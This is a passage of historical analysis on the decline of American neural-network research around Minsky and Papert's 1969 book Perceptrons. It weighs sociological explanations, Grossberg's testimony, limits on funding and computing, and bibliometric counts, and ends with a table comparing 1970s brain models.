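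In 1981 few people in American AI cared about neural networks, so Minsky could safely take credit for ending research on them. By 1988 they were popular, and the same claim had become an accusation against him. The later account, that the research had already halted before the book, fits the dates better, because two of the three main American laboratories had changed subject by the time it came out. But Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons in public since about 1960, so he may still have contributed to the halt.

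Charles Rosen of SRI told Olazaran that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business" and that Minsky's circle considered SRI's work a waste of time. But when Rosen explained why his group stopped, he talked about money and slow progress. Nilsson still expected networks to be useful one day, but felt that the group had gone about as far as it could. Peter Hart, who arrived at SRI in 1966, remembered that the approach had "intellectually run out of esteem". Minsky's criticism probably helped lower that esteem, but none of the three named it as the reason for stopping.

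### How a narrow result got a wide reading

Olazaran's own explanation, in his 1991 thesis and again in a 1996 article, starts from the principle in the sociology of science that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone never ends a controversy. It ends when one side has gathered so many allies that disputing its interpretation becomes too difficult. Minsky and Papert had the support of ARPA's favoured laboratories and the advantage of the digital computer. A serial program for parity takes a few lines, so showing that parity was hard for perceptrons also showed how well the rival approach handled it. Rosenblatt had a shrinking grant and one favourable review, by Block. Most people therefore took theorems about one layer of weights, together with a guess about several layers, as a proof that neural networks were a dead end.

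In *One AI or Many?*, Papert conceded that the "universalism" of AI, its search for a single mechanism behind all intelligence, made it almost inevitable that the field would take the book as proof that neural nets were "universally bad". To researchers looking for one such mechanism, showing that a machine cannot do something looks like showing that it is the wrong machine. Papert added that funding encouraged universalism, because sponsors wanted to hear that their money would bring more than the immediate product. He said that he and Minsky had asked what networks were good for, and that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do.

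Minsky and Papert were partly responsible for how their book was read, since it called most writing on perceptrons "without scientific value" and the extension to many layers "sterile". But many readers went beyond what it proved, and some still do. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between symbolic and network methods, notes that Minsky and Papert were attacking a simplified, single-layer perceptron. The same sentence concludes that they showed that neural networks could not compute exclusive-or "and therefore had no future". In a 1994 remark quoted by Liu, Minsky joked that the book was "often cited but never read", like the Necronomicon, the imaginary book of magic in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

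Olazaran is less convincing on why the engineers left. He argues that the controversy itself decides which side is technically superior, so that superiority cannot explain how the controversy ended. This may hold for the question of whether parity is a fair test, but it does not hold for the lack of a rule for training two layers. Olazaran himself documents that Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group all badly wanted to train two layers and failed for reasons that had nothing to do with their opponents.

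Olazaran also uses a remark by Allen Newell, who wrote in 1983 that the emergence of symbolic AI was essentially complete by 1965, but that he could not find an event to mark it. Olazaran suggests the crisis of neural networks as the event. If Newell's date is right, though, symbolic AI was already established four years before the book appeared, so the book could have helped to justify that position but could not have created it.

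Olazaran sees David Marr's move from neural models to machine vision as another result of the controversy, and dates it to the early 1980s. Marr moved in 1973, and the reasons he gave were unrelated to the 1969 theorems. But Minsky and Papert's laboratory invited him, and a well-funded laboratory can change what researchers work on even if its arguments don't persuade them.

### Grossberg at MIT

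Stephen Grossberg, who taught mathematics at MIT while Minsky and Papert were running its AI laboratory, gave the most direct testimony of their hostility. In 1989 he wrote that everyone who had managed to work on neural networks in the 1960s and 1970s could attest to the "dampening effects" of the pair's opposition. He said he had seen their "intellectual indifference and political hostility" towards his own discoveries as a professor there from 1967 to 1975.

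Grossberg described his career at MIT in more detail in the 1993 interview published by Anderson and Rosenfeld. MIT promoted him after a year, and he received a verbal promise of a full professorship. Then a recession came, and the university started cutting junior staff. His department wrote to about fifty people for opinions of his work. Some replied that he deserved a Nobel Prize, and others asked, in effect, who he thought he was to model the mind. To break the deadlock, the department consulted Lighthill, who had just attacked AI in Britain. Grossberg suspected that some colleagues hoped for a damning letter, but Lighthill sent three or four pages of praise, saying that Grossberg was doing exactly what AI should have done. MIT still let him go.

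In this version Grossberg lost his post because of the recession and the divided letters, and he doesn't blame Minsky or Papert. Both accounts could be true, since hostility on campus may have influenced people's opinions of him, but that is a guess. His dates also conflict. He told the interviewers that he finally got tenure at Boston University in 1975, after some years there, so he could not have held a post at MIT until 1975.

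Much of his isolation began before the book. As a graduate student in the mid-1960s he wrote a monograph of about five hundred pages, and his professors helped him send it to 125 laboratories, but he found that hardly anyone was ready to understand it. A journal rejected all ten of the articles he drew from it. A referee later told him that they would probably have accepted one article but didn't know what to do with ten. So it was hard to interest American researchers in neural models of the mind even when perceptron research was still being funded.

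Grossberg also remembered meeting "a lot of very smart people who just vanished from the field". If the book did harm after 1969, it probably did most of it among students and young researchers choosing a subject. That harm would be hard to document, because people who never publish leave very little evidence.

### Slow computers and missing rules

Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's grants at ONR, remembered a gradual loss of interest rather than a defeat. He told Olazaran that the attitude was that Rosenblatt's device had worked in a simple way but had no future, and chips holding many thousands of components were still years away. His colleague Marvin Denicoff said that any funding programme makes 80 or 90 per cent of the progress it will ever make within a few years, and after that "the hill climbing is very steep and very slow". This was badly wrong as a forecast for neural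 networks, but it is a believable description of how a funding officer decides when to stop.

Yovits's point about electronics needs some qualification. The IBM 704, used for the 1958 press demonstration, could perform about 12,000 operations a second, according to *Reflections on connectionist modeling*. The San Diego group's network needed 2,232 presentations to learn exclusive-or. If each took a hundred operations, the 704 would have finished in under half a minute.

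A useful task needs far more computation. LeCun's postal-code network of 1989 was trained on about 168,000 examples, counting repeats. At six arithmetic operations per connection for each example, training its 64,700 connections took some 65 billion operations, or about two months of non-stop work for the 704. A Control Data 6600, the fastest computer of 1964, could have done it in less than a day.

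By the mid-1960s a large computer could have trained a network to do something practical, if anyone had had a training rule and several thousand digitised examples. Such a computer cost millions of dollars, far more than Rosenblatt's grants could have covered. The network groups had also put much of their effort into building special analogue machines, and Olazaran notes that analogue computing lost its market to digital machines around 1965. The lack of a training rule was the more basic problem, because no amount of money could have bought one, but slow and expensive computers made it harder to find one by experiment.

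### What publication and membership counts measure

In February 2018, Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of scientific articles, and found 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI. They plotted the influence of the two approaches from 1935 to 2005. Neural networks were more influential at first, but symbolic AI was ahead from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s. Neural networks were clearly dominant again only from the mid-1990s.

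In Cardon and colleagues' curve, symbolic AI overtook neural network research several years before the 1969 book, which does not fit well with their description of the book as an "excommunication" with definitive consequences. Symbolic AI also kept its lead for some years after back-propagation had become well known. But the curve shows a ratio, so it would have moved in the same direction if network research had held steady while symbolic AI grew.

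The curve is also a poor guide to how much network research people were doing at the time. It counts the works cited by two groups of publications, which Cardon and colleagues found by searching for terms such as "perceptron", "artificial neural network", "Hopfield network" and "deep learning" for one group, and "expert system", "Lisp" and "Prolog" for the other. Hardly anyone used most of the network terms before the 1980s. The titles of Marr's paper on the cerebellum, von der Malsburg's on the visual cortex and Kohonen's on associative memory contain none of them. Such a paper affects the curve mainly if a later author who used the terms cited it. The curve therefore shows which older work later researchers cited, and a model that only physiologists read would hardly appear in it.

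A single worldwide curve also doesn't show differences between countries. Olazaran's list of the main network researchers of the 1970s, which he says is incomplete, gives a rough idea of them. It names five researchers in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan, whereas the three largest groups of the early 1960s were all American. The list omits Marr's early work, Albus and Nakano, and it counts people Olazaran considered important, not papers or jobs. It still suggests that the decline was mostly American.

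The figures for symbolic AI are better. In an article on the "first AI winter" in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh used the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, while "cybernetics" and "automata" declined sharply.

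SIGART's membership figures show that interest in AI was growing, so the troubles of neural networks in that decade were not part of a general collapse of the subject. They don't show how much money laboratories had, and anyone could join for the price of a subscription. They also don't measure interest in brain modelling, since many brain modellers published in biological journals and had no reason to join. The declining use of the word "cybernetics" may be a better guide, since neural networks had belonged to that older movement, but work can continue under another name after a word goes out of fashion.

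In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh makes a similar point about AI itself. He treats the term as a brand that covered only symbolic work from the 1970s to the 1990s, while network methods went by names such as pattern recognition. Seven AI textbooks were published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight people who wrote them had degrees from MIT or Stanford. By the early 1980s the leading textbooks no longer mentioned networks at all, so a student who learned the subject from them would not have known there was an alternative to symbolic methods.

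The concentration of money helped keep the definition narrow. Cardon and colleagues take Fleck's figure of 75 per cent as the share of ARPA and Air Force money for AI that went to a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, rather than as ARPA's share of American AI funding. On either reading, a few people had great influence well before 1969.

### The brain models side by side

These counts do not show what happened to individual brain models. The table lists employers as well as sponsors, and work listed under an employer may also have had grants.

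| Model | Place | Employer or sponsor | Task | Learning rule | Did the 1969 limits apply? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marr's cerebellum, 1969 | Cambridge, England | Trinity College | Recognise the context for a practised movement | Active synapses strengthen when the climbing fibre fires | Yes, but the task does not involve parity or connectedness | Experiments found weakening instead; the general scheme survives |
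| Albus's cerebellum, 1971 | Maryland | NASA | The same | Active synapses weaken when the climbing fibre fires | Yes, as for Marr | Experiments confirmed the weakening; Albus built a robot controller on the same principle |
| Willshaw's Associative Net, 1969–71 | Edinburgh | The university; Royal Society post for Longuet-Higgins | Recall one pattern from another | A switch turns on when both its lines are active | Only if each output line receives part of the input | Became a standard model for calculating memory capacity |
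| Kohonen's and Anderson's memories, 1972 | Helsinki; New York | Helsinki University of Technology; Rockefeller University | The same | Hebb's rule, with weights as sums of products | As for Willshaw | Led to the brain-state-in-a-box; Kohonen turned to self-organising maps |
| Wilson and Cowan's populations, 1972 | Chicago | University of Chicago | Hold activity or produce rhythms | None | No, because it has feedback and classifies nothing | Now a standard part of whole-brain simulations |
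| Amari's networks, 1972–77 | Tokyo | University of Tokyo | Store stable patterns; hold a position | Hebb's rule for the memory, none for the position | Only within a single step, because of feedback | Anticipated Hopfield; fruit-fly recordings support the moving bump |
| Von der Malsburg's cortex, 1973 | Göttingen | Max Planck Society | Become selective for the angle of a line | Hebb's rule with a fixed total weight | Hardly, since every cell received the whole retina | Led to models of orderly maps and to Kohonen's maps |
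| Grossberg's networks, 1973–76 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, then Boston | MIT, with a Sloan fellowship; Boston University | Hold patterns; sort inputs into categories | A winning cell's weights move towards the input | Only within a single step, because of feedback | Became adaptive resonance theory |
| Fukushima's cognitron and neocognitron, 1975–80 | Tokyo | NHK, the broadcaster | Recognise digits and letters | Only the most active cell in a neighbourhood learns | No, because it trains several layers | Its layout reappeared in convolutional networks |
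| Marr and Poggio's stereo network, 1976 | MIT and Tübingen | ARPA, through ONR | Match the images in the two eyes | None | Only within a single step, because of feedback | Marr and Poggio replaced it in 1979 |

None of these models requires working out which hidden unit caused an error, so the modellers were not held up by the lack of a training rule that had stopped Widrow and the SRI group. They worked with equations and fairly small simulations, so they had little use for the large machines that Rosenblatt could not afford. Max Planck scientists and engineers at a Japanese broadcaster also did not depend on which AI research ARPA chose to fund.

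The models differed most in how testable they were. Marr's theory of the cerebellum made a prediction that experiments could contradict, while Wilson and Cowan's equations depended on connection strengths that nobody could measure. Von der Malsburg's network showed that a mechanism was sufficient, but not that the cortex uses it. Fukushima's networks had less support from biology but could be judged by whether they recognised digits. They also had the greatest influence on later machines.

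Whether the 1969 theorems applied to a model is a poor guide to its later fate. Their limits apply to both theories of the cerebellum, which still guide experiments. They do not apply to the stereo network as a whole, but its designers gave it up after three years because human vision did not work that way. Ten models are too few to establish a rule, but when they were judged as explanations of the brain, evidence from physiology and psychology mattered more than whether a network could compute parity.

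But the research that survived was badly scattered. Yovits had helped organise three conferences on self-organising systems between 1959 and 1962, where people working on such networks could meet. Anderson told Olazaran that he and Hinton held the La Jolla meeting in 1979 because researchers were doing similar things "but they weren't in communication". Rumelhart remembered Fukushima, Grossberg, Amari, Kohonen and others working in isolation, hardly visible to people in AI or psychology.
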